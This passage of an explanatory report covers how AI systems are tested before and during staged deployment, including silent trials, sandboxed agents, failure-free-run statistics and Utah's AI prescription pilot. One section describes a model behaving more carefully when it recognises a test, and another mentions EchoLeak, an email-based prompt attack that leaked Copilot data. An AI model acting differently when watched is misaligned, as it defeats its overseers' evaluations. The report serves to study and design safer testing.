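| 32 findings, chosen after clinicians reviewed the data | 95.9% | 21.6% |
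| All 41 findings first rated as high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The clinicians' choice of 32 findings looks sensible. The team estimated that using all 41 would have prioritised about 2,250 more X-rays over the two months and caught roughly two more cancers. An X-ray without priority stays in the ordinary queue, where a radiologist still reads it. The trusts used the results to configure the software and to prepare a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NHS organisations prepare one under the DCB0160 standard.

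Nobody followed the 13,802 patients to see who had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did, based on earlier studies and audits. They report that 99.95% of the X-rays without priority would be free of lung cancer, but the same assumption makes 99% of all the X-rays free of it. They also left out past cancers for which the original report mentioned no abnormality, because moving those X-rays up the queue would not have changed the patient's care. This is reasonable for a tool that only reorders a queue, but it means the 95.9% does not cover cancers that radiologists overlook, so it would be poor evidence for letting the software clear X-rays by itself. The team included staff from the software's supplier, and it chose the findings and measured their performance on the same X-rays, which may have slightly inflated the result.

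The quality of silent trials varies widely. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed them worldwide for the journal *Nature Health*, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises their findings. Some trials measured things of no clinical use, while others did the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. A supplier's claim that a product "passed a silent trial" is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the trial measured.

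There is also little evidence from later stages. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of medical AI after its development and included only 18. They describe the direct evidence from live use as limited, mostly from wealthy countries and weighted towards radiology.

### What hidden outputs leave out

Hiding the outputs protects patients, but it also prevents researchers from learning how staff would respond to them. Bramley and colleagues say their design had the advantage of removing the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, but it also made that bias impossible to measure. Once the software is live, a radiologist might read the other four-fifths of the X-rays less carefully because she knows the software did not flag them as urgent.

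*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't directly show that the system saves work either. This is a serious gap for an organisation buying the system because it is short of staff. The software can put an X-ray at the top of the list, but the patient benefits only if somebody has time to read it sooner and act on it. Joshi and colleagues therefore want developers to regard medical AI as an intervention, like a treatment, and to measure whether it changes decisions and whether patients do better as a result. A good result in a silent trial is a reason to let staff start using the outputs under close observation, but it is not yet evidence that the service will improve.

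### Testing an agent without letting it act

AI agents need a more elaborate test setup because each action affects what the agent sees next. Suppose an agent in shadow mode tries to merge two incident records in a dispatch database. If the testers block the request, the agent receives an error and may do something it would not have done in live use. If they let it through, the test changes live records.

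Testers usually run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which its actions can do no harm. They copy the live database and feed the copy the same new incidents that the original receives. They give the agent an account that works only on the copy. If it tries to text a caller or page an ambulance crew, a stand-in program records the message and returns a realistic reply. At the end of a shift, the testers compare the copy with the database that the staff maintained. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes similar protections, including permissions limited to what the task needs, checks before and after each action, and a way to undo actions.

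The isolation has to prevent data leaks as well as live actions. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since patched it. An agent in shadow mode reads real messages and records, so a similar attack could make it leak them if it had an open internet connection.

A copy also becomes less realistic over time. If the agent merges two incidents that the staff keep apart, later updates to one of them no longer have a matching record. The testers can restore the copy every few hours, but then they can't see mistakes that take days to develop.

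### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody designed it to. Developers reward models for good behaviour in training exercises, many of which resemble tests. A model could therefore learn to be careful when a task looks like an exercise without being equally careful in ordinary work. Invented names, a nearly empty database or an unusually convenient chance to break a rule could all reveal that a task is a test.

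This is a reason to prefer shadow mode to simulation when both are possible, since shadow mode uses real inputs. The benefit is smaller for agents, which may also recognise a test from a stand-in program that replies too quickly or a crew that never arrives. Testers can reduce the problem by basing exercises on real past incidents and making the replies more lifelike. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in the sandbox with its behaviour in the first weeks of supervised live work. If the two differ sharply, the sandbox results deserve little weight. The problem is much smaller for a system such as the Manchester X-ray software, which receives the same kind of image in testing and live use and has no obvious way to tell the two settings apart.

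### What US federal agencies must do

American federal agencies must test some AI systems before using them. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Trump and Biden administrations' rules to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

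OMB requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its likely impact and run tests that simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* and other legal summaries. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harm, train its operators, provide a fail-safe, and give those affected a way to appeal.

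An agency must pause or stop any high-impact use that lacks a required safeguard, unless it grants a waiver. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that agencies must track waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly. The National Law Review adds that they must publish a justification. Outsiders should therefore at least be able to see when an agency has waived a safeguard.

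Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and the results were mixed. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* draws on agencies' inventories and the news site's questions to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for its 90 high-impact systems in use and withdrew four others. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed it was still developing a monitoring plan and had not completed an independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

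Whether the rules apply also depends on how an agency classifies its systems. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and differed substantially in how many they called high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In August 2026, the government's personnel office said that software supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OMB memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Such software would then be exempt from the testing requirement. In October, the Department of Homeland Security issued a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Because the directive is the department's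 own, such a waiver presumably would not excuse the department from OMB's disclosure rules.

An entry in the Energy Department's inventory shows how little the public may learn about a system used in emergencies. Since January 2025 the department has used software from the company Dataminr to report incidents around its sites, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The inventory describes the AI as working "in place of a large team". FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* found no information in the entry about how the department limits the risks, and the department did not respond to its questions.

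The entry is less alarming than the headline. The "large team" would have developed a comparable system, so the department may not have replaced any emergency staff. The software supplies information, and people can still decide what to do with it. The entry seems to have appeared before the April deadline, and a missing description doesn't prove that nobody tested the software. But if the software overlooks a fire near a nuclear site, the people on duty may not know they need to respond. The inventory doesn't show whether the department ran the software alongside another source of reports before relying on it, or how many incidents the software missed.

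## How much failure-free running counts as enough

A clean test record is stronger evidence the longer it is. A system that misses one emergency in ten still has a 12% chance of recognising 20 in a row. Before a trial starts, a centre can work out how many cases it needs to make that kind of luck unlikely.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases. Its chance of passing one case is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would have given the system less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05, which gives:

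*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system handles *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. So 300 failure-free cases give a bound of about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

The bound means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 299 cases without a failure at most one time in 20. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. That chance also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test, which the formula ignores.

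### How long the call line would need

In the call-line example, only the 30 emergencies a day count towards the miss rate. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, the system must recognise 299 in a row, which takes about 10 days in shadow mode. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 in a row, or about 100 days, and showing one below 0.01% takes more than two and a half years.

The invented system misses 2% of emergencies, so it would almost certainly fail even the 10-day test. It would miss about six of the 299 emergencies on average, and would have about a one in 420 chance of missing none.

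A miss doesn't have to end the trial, but it makes the trial longer. These are the numbers of emergencies needed to show a miss rate below 1%:

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed | Days in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 10 |
| 1 | 473 | 16 |
| 2 | 628 | 21 |
| 3 | 773 | 26 |

The centre has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it plans for 299 emergencies but extends the trial each time the system misses one, a bad system gets several chances to pass, and the risk of approving it rises above 5%.

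Even good systems can easily fail the shortest test. A system that misses only 0.5% of emergencies, half the limit, has a 22% chance of recognising 299 in a row. If the test instead uses 773 emergencies and allows three misses, the system's chance of passing roughly doubles, to 46%. A centre that chooses the shortest test to save time may therefore reject a system that a longer trial would have accepted.

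Whether the system passes also depends on the limit chosen. If the line's tired staff miss 5% of emergencies, a system that misses six in 299 probably does better, because the upper bound on its miss rate is about 4%. With a 1% limit, the system would fail on the same 10 days of evidence. The comparison with staff gives the best statistical argument for moving fast, but the centre can make it only if it has measured its own staff's miss rate.

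### What 250 reviewed cases show

Some rules, such as Utah's rule of 250 reviewed cases, set a number of cases instead of a failure rate. If reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1.2%. The system could still make about 120 serious errors in its next 10,000 cases and be consistent with that result.

A rule should also count only the cases that matter, which on the invented line are emergencies rather than all calls. A run of 250 consecutive calls would take about four hours and include about five emergencies. Even if the system recognised all five, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 45%.

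### How haste breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and have the same mix as future cases, that somebody recognises every failure, and that the system doesn't change.

A hurried trial can easily include the wrong mix of calls. It may miss seasonal emergencies, and if the people who check the results work office hours, it may also leave out the night, when more callers are drunk or whispering.

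Calls about the same event are not independent tests. If three people report each fire and the software handles all three calls alike, 299 calls amount to about 100 separate tests, and the bound rises from 1% to 3%. A busy storm weekend is therefore a poor source of test cases, even though it supplies many calls quickly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note a similar problem in self-driving cars, where one decision by the software often affects the next, so independence is at best an approximation.

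Unrecognised failures make a record look cleaner than it is. If reviewers spot only half of the missed emergencies, a clean run of 299 shows only that the miss rate is below about 2%. A centre without spare staff will struggle to make the follow-up calls that would reveal the other misses.

A record can also be too vague to use if it shows when the software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Suppose a day's log shows four errors in 1,500 calls. Four needless transfers would be an excellent result, but four missed emergencies out of 30 would be a terrible one. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

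The fourth assumption fails when a supplier fixes a fault during the trial. Strictly, the count should return to zero, because the earlier cases tested a different system. But if the team keeps restarting until it gets a clean run, a faulty system can pass by chance. A system that misses exactly 1% of emergencies passes the 299-case test 5% of the time. If the fixes achieve nothing, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40%.

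### Where testing runs out

A call centre can wait 100 days, but some systems have to meet failure limits too strict for any test of practical length to confirm. Aviation rules, for example, require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar requirement in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

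Developers could also find and fix faults, measure how quickly the software improves, and project the trend forward. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

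Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that rarely makes decisions but can be run quickly in testing. A system that receives one input a month could in theory be tested to this standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. X-ray software is closer to this case than flight controls are, as long as testers have enough suitable stored images.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the level of safety required of the most critical software is often beyond what anyone can demonstrate, even if the software achieves it. To predict failure-free operation over a much longer period than they have observed, assessors have to rely mostly on what they believed before the test.

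Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, examines the same problem for self-driving cars. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is at least as low. This figure also follows from the 3/*n* rule. Other comparisons in the report require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide the evidence before the cars go on sale.

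The time needed to accumulate enough failure-free driving depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years, while 10,000 would need six weeks. But the six-week test would require a company to deploy 10,000 cars before it had finished testing them.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That nearly matches the 275 million, but the calculation also requires that nobody died and that the system stayed the same. Waymo has almost certainly changed its software many times. The total also combines very different places. Atlanta accounts for 8.6 million miles, and even with no deaths, that distance alone could rule out only a death rate above about 35 per 100 million miles,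 which is far worse than that of human drivers.

### Letting limited use earn wider use

Testing therefore seems unable to justify wide use, because only wide use can provide the evidence needed. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) suggests a way around this problem. It asks whether a system is likely to get through the next limited period without a mishap, rather than whether it is safe enough for its whole life. Modest confidence justifies a little use, and if that goes well, the record justifies more.

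*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how confidence in an aircraft can build in stages. The Airbus A320 series had by then made more than 62 million flights, while the tests before an aircraft's certification might include only about 1,000. That many test flights can't support a prediction about millions of flights, but they may support one about a small fleet's first six months. Those flights then add to the evidence for predicting the next six months.

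The model that Bishop and colleagues propose starts with a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design faults. This is the assessor's *prior confidence*, meaning confidence based on everything known before operation begins. Let *s* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the period so far without a mishap. If the next period is *k* times as long, a faulty system would get through both with probability *s*^(*k* + 1). In a simplified form of their formula, the chance that the next period will be free of mishaps, given a clean record so far, is:

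(*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s*^(*k* + 1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s*)

Nobody knows *s*, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest chance of no mishap in the next period. Suppose the prior confidence is 90% and the next period is five times as long as the last. The worst value of *s* is then about 0.7, because a more serious fault would probably have caused a mishap already, while a much milder one would probably not cause one in the next period either. Even at that value, the chance of no mishap is 94%.

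The table gives some of their results for how much prior confidence an assessor needs before extending operation, given a failure-free record so far.

| Length of the next period | Prior needed for 95% confidence of no mishap | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the period so far | 50% | 86% |
| The same as the period so far | 82% | 96% |
| Five times the period so far | 92% | 98% |
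| 100 times the period so far | 95% | 99% |

If operation is extended only briefly, a clean record can bring an assessor who was only 50% sure at the start to 95%. The record adds almost nothing for a period 100 times as long, as Littlewood and Strigini had warned.

These periods measure the amount of use, so they get shorter on the calendar when use grows. If the prior supports a period five times as long as the failure-free record, a fleet of fixed size with one failure-free year can run for another five. A fleet that has been growing at a steady rate, and continues to do so, can run for only about another year and a half, because more vehicles use up the allowance faster. Similarly, if an AI system goes from handling a tenth of a call line's traffic to handling all of it, an allowance of 500 days shrinks to 50.

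### Applying the idea to a system that will sometimes fail

The model suits simple systems best. Bishop and colleagues think an assessor could reasonably believe that a basic safety monitor, such as one that brakes a factory vehicle for a fixed obstacle, has no dangerous faults. They don't think that belief is reasonable for a car in city traffic, where the model works only for an early period with few vehicles. Software that interprets frightened callers is closer to the car, so an assessor has little reason to start with much confidence that it will never miss an emergency.

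For such a system, a centre can use a simpler version of the same idea and decide how many misses it could tolerate in the next stage. Suppose a different system on the invented line recognises 299 emergencies in a row, which gives a bound of 1% on its miss rate. If the centre will accept one expected miss, the next stage can include 100 emergencies. That stage would last about 33 days at a tenth of the traffic, but little more than three days at full traffic.

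If the system recognises those 100 as well, the record grows to 399 emergencies, the bound falls to 0.75%, and the next stage can include about 133. If it misses one of them instead, the bound rises to about 1.2% and the next stage shrinks to about 84. Under this rule, as long as the system misses none, each stage can be about a third the size of the record so far, so it would need about eight stages to go from 299 emergencies to nearly 3,000.

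In Bishop and colleagues' model, a single mishap destroys all confidence in future operation. They consider this reasonable early on. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong sign that something is wrong.

Live stages put real callers at risk, so a centre should first collect whatever evidence it can in shadow mode and use live stages only for what shadow mode can't test. The two can also run at the same time. With a tenth of the traffic live, the system could still judge recordings of the other 27 emergencies a day without affecting the response to them.

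### What the first step rests on

The weakest part of the argument is the prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues say it usually comes from good development practice and extensive checks, but they give examples of expensive, carefully checked systems that had serious flaws. The early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that even a thorough assessment may be wrong.

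Strigini (2025) showed in a workshop talk how much a small doubt matters. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system's chance of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, but if they are wrong, the chance is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Improving the claim to one in a billion would make almost no difference. Safe operation under strict monitoring helps because it gradually makes the one-in-100 case less likely.

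A short-staffed organisation that buys a lightly tested system may have little basis for prior confidence except the supplier's results from elsewhere. Earlier results can be a weak guide, as the Toronto kidney model showed when it failed its first silent trial. If local testing leaves an assessor only 50% sure of a system, then by the table, the next period can be only a fifth as long as the last, however urgent the staff shortage. Bootstrapping is a good reason to start small, but it does not justify a large first step.

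### Why a retrained model can't inherit the record

A retrained system is a new system, so the old version's failure-free record doesn't automatically apply to it. Bishop and colleagues would count that record toward the new version if its developer could convincingly show that the change hadn't made it less safe, but it is hard for the developer to be sure of that.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality before its software or city changes. Even if the assessor is 80% confident that the new situation is safer, the car may need to drive many millions of miles in it, because the old miles can't rule out the most important possibility, that the car was safe before the change but isn't now.

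*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence from an old setting counts in a new one. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 situations. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. After 200 summer situations without a failure, confidence that the car meets the target is 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter situations. The winter evidence raises confidence about as much as 120 more failure-free summer situations would.

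That exchange rate depends on the numbers Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose, and their example is favourable because the car stays the same. They leave software changes for future work. When a call-taking system is retrained, the software changes but the callers stay the same, so the old record counts only as far as evidence shows that the new version is no worse, such as a comparison of both versions on the same calls.

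Frequent retraining can therefore make a strict limit impossible to confirm. If the supplier retrained the invented line's system every month, each version would meet about 900 emergencies before the next replaced it. Even a month without a miss would show only that the version's miss rate was below about 0.33%, and no version would run long enough to meet the 2,995 emergencies needed to confirm a limit of 0.1%.

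## Transferring the work in stages

In a *staged transfer*, an organisation gives an AI system more cases or more authority in steps, each of which depends on the results of the last. The organisation sets the condition for taking the next step, called a *gate*, in advance. Small steps limit the harm if the system performs worse than it did in testing, and they give staff time to learn how it fails.

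### What grows at each stage

An organisation can send the system a larger share of the cases, give it new types of case, or let it make more decisions without a person. In the call-line example, the centre might raise the system's share from a tenth of the calls to half, have it take crash reports as well as questions about opening hours, or let it end calls that a dispatcher used to close. An organisation with several sites can also start using the system at more of them.

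These changes carry different risks. Giving the system a larger share of the same calls mostly produces more of the errors the centre already knows about. The system in the example would miss about 22 emergencies a year at a tenth of the traffic and 219 at full traffic. Adding a new type of call can introduce errors that nobody has seen before. Giving the system more authority may not change its error rate, but it removes the person who was catching some of the errors.

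It is therefore better to change one thing at a time. If the centre doubles the traffic, adds crash reports and stops listening in in the same week, and misses then rise, nobody will know which change to undo.

A system's authority should usually grow last. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels for medical systems. At the first level, the system looks for discrepancies and alerts staff. At the second, it makes recommendations that people review. At the third, it may act directly in a few clearly defined uses, still under supervision. They object to the common assumption that a good model should automatically get more autonomy. Under their framework, a system moves up after "sufficient" or "convincing" confirmation that it is reliable, so a hospital that adopts it still has to decide what results would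 be enough.

### What goes into a gate

A usable gate specifies what the organisation will measure, over how many cases, what result counts as a pass, and who decides. Suppose the system on the invented line takes a tenth of the calls while a dispatcher listens, and so handles three emergencies a day. The tired staff miss 5% of emergencies, and the centre wants good evidence that the system does better before doubling the system's share of calls. One suitable gate would allow at most four misses in the next 181 emergencies, about 60 days of calls. A system that misses 5% of emergencies would pass slightly less than one time in 20, while one that misses 2% would pass about 70% of the time.

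The measure should concern the harm that the next stage could cause, which here means missed emergencies rather than calls answered or minutes saved.

Neither the supplier nor a manager whose rota already depends on the system should decide whether it has passed. A small centre that has nobody else could ask a neighbouring centre or its medical director to decide.

The plan also needs a trigger, meaning a result that returns the system to an earlier stage. Stepping back should require less evidence than moving forward, because a false alarm wastes staff time but a late response can lead to a death. The invented line could step back after three missed emergencies in a week. At a tenth of the traffic, a system that misses 2% of emergencies would set off this trigger by chance less than once every two years. If a faulty update raised the miss rate to 20%, it would go off in about four weeks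 out of five.

The centre has to recalculate the trigger at each stage. At full traffic, the same trigger would go off in most weeks even if the system had not changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Some events should set it off on their own, such as a missed emergency in which somebody dies.

### Why the gate has to come before the results

Suppose the system misses its fifth emergency on day 50, after the centre has already promised some call-takers to another team. A manager listens to the recordings and notices that one caller mumbled and another hung up after a few seconds. Both excuses sound reasonable, but nobody removes the unusually easy calls from the successes. If the centre is willing to excuse two misses, a system no better than the tired staff has about a 20% chance of passing instead of 5%.

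Choosing the measure afterwards causes the same problem. A centre that looks at ten measures will probably find one that has improved.

If an organisation discovers that a gate measures the wrong thing, it can still write a new condition. It should then test the system against new cases rather than apply the new condition to results it has already seen.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has published the contract for an unusually ambitious staged transfer. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Normally only licensed professionals can authorise a renewal, but the state's AI policy office can relax such rules temporarily to test a product.

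Staff shortages are part of the case for the pilot. In its proposal, Doctronic notes that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which has signatures from October 2025 despite being titled a draft.

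A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

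The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain management drugs, ADHD medicines and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The list in the contract has 192 entries, including ordinary pain relievers such as ibuprofen and naproxen, so the exclusion doesn't cover all pain drugs. The contract rules out all controlled substances but allows several blood thinners, such as apixaban, which can cause serious bleeding in patients who shouldn't take them.

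The contract describes three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

It also lists what Doctronic must measure in the first phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks, so the 250 on its own is only a quota. One of the measures, the share of requests the AI approves, could even reward carelessness, because it will rise if the AI asks fewer questions that might reveal a reason to refuse.

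The state has since tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 for each group of medicines. Becker's Hospital Review had already described a rule of 250 per class in January, so the public account and the signed contract differed from the start. The office must still approve each move to the second phase. It has also removed butalbital and the irregular-heartbeat medicine flecainide from the list.

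This change made the test harder, though changing a gate partway through a trial is usually a bad sign. Under the original rule, the AI could have qualified to renew blood thinners after 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets. If the office's groups are the nine drug classes in the contract, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group moves on.

The groups may still be too broad. The class for inflammation and pain contains hay fever tablets, steroids and hydroxychloroquine, a treatment for lupus. The AI could reach 250 renewals in that class after handling only a few lupus patients. Even after 250 flawless renewals, it could still have a rate of serious errors as high as about 1.2%.

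### What agreement with doctors shows

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results the state released after five months. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged the escalation appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious the rest.

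At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew, and a doctor would want to know more about roughly 65 of them. The same agreement rate becomes more worrying as the AI gains authority. In the first phase, the doctor can ask before the patient gets the medicine. In the second, the prescription would already be at the pharmacy. In the third, doctors who sampled 5–10% of renewals would see only three to seven of the 65.

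The 31% of escalations that doctors found overcautious are less of a concern. The office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was not rushing to reduce it. That is sensible while doctors can handle the extra cases.

Agreement can also miss errors, because the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem and the software never drew it out, the doctor could agree with the AI and both would be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers part of this problem when it examines whether renewals should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. It points out that the comparison should be with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions, which is fair. But a gate based on agreement can't settle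 the question, because neither the AI nor the reviewer sees what is missing.

An agreement rate also doesn't measure what happened to the patients. It counts a trivial disagreement the same as a dangerous one, so Doctronic separately rates the risk in each disputed case. About three months into the pilot, all the reported cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. An outside team had found ways that someone might deliberately exploit the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped anyone.

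The 91% figure is hard to interpret because no one has published how often two doctors would agree with each other on the same requests. If doctors agree 92% of the time, the AI is doing about as well as a colleague, but if they agree 99% of the time, it is doing much worse.

Doctronic's earlier results show how poorly a score can carry over from one task to another. In its proposal, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. In the pilot, doctors approved 91% of its prescription renewals, so the earlier figure was a poor forecast. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the system got worse, because renewing a prescription is a different job.

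### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had gone live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

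The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It said medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also invited the board to review the agreement rates together as the data came in. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* quotes a Doctronic spokesperson making much the same argument about physician oversight.

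This answers the objection to the first phase fairly well, but not the objection to the later phases. If each renewal needs a doctor's judgement, having doctors review the first 250 would not make it safe to skip their review of the 251st. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned in May that human review in such pilots "becomes episodic rather than continuous". The state's best answer would be evidence that the AI's own assessment is as good as a doctor's, which the first phase should produce. But the board could hardly judge that evidence in advance without a pass mark.

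The board also had little say over who oversaw the programme. As of July, the overseers were five AI specialists, none of them doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The medical board has since formed a working group that meets the AI office regularly and comments on new proposals.

### Wider scope before the first gate

In an article on the pilot, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of another danger, which TechTarget describes as "scope creep". A vendor makes significant changes to a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. A system allowed to renew drugs for high blood pressure could gradually take on harder work, and each addition might look too small to need a new review.

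Utah's programme widened in October 2026, though not quite in this way. The state added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It had already approved a refill pilot by Legion Health limited to psychiatric medicines. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

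Each company has its own agreement, so Doctronic didn't gain permission to treat acne. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state also announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots. Even so, officials had reassured the medical board in April that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. Six months later, they let another company's AI do so, before the first pilot had publicly passed its first gate.

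The rules for the acne pilot are better than those in Doctronic's original contract. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The company, Nolla Health, can apply for lighter review only after doctors and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI misses no "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that bars the system from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or under 18. A severe adverse event or critical system failure pauses any independent prescribing and returns the whole service to full review.

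These rules include a pass mark, a body that decides and a trigger for stepping back. A perfect record on hard stops would be weak evidence if only a dozen of the first few hundred patients were ineligible. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% mark, although it's unclear whether the office would count a doctor's request for more information as a disagreement.

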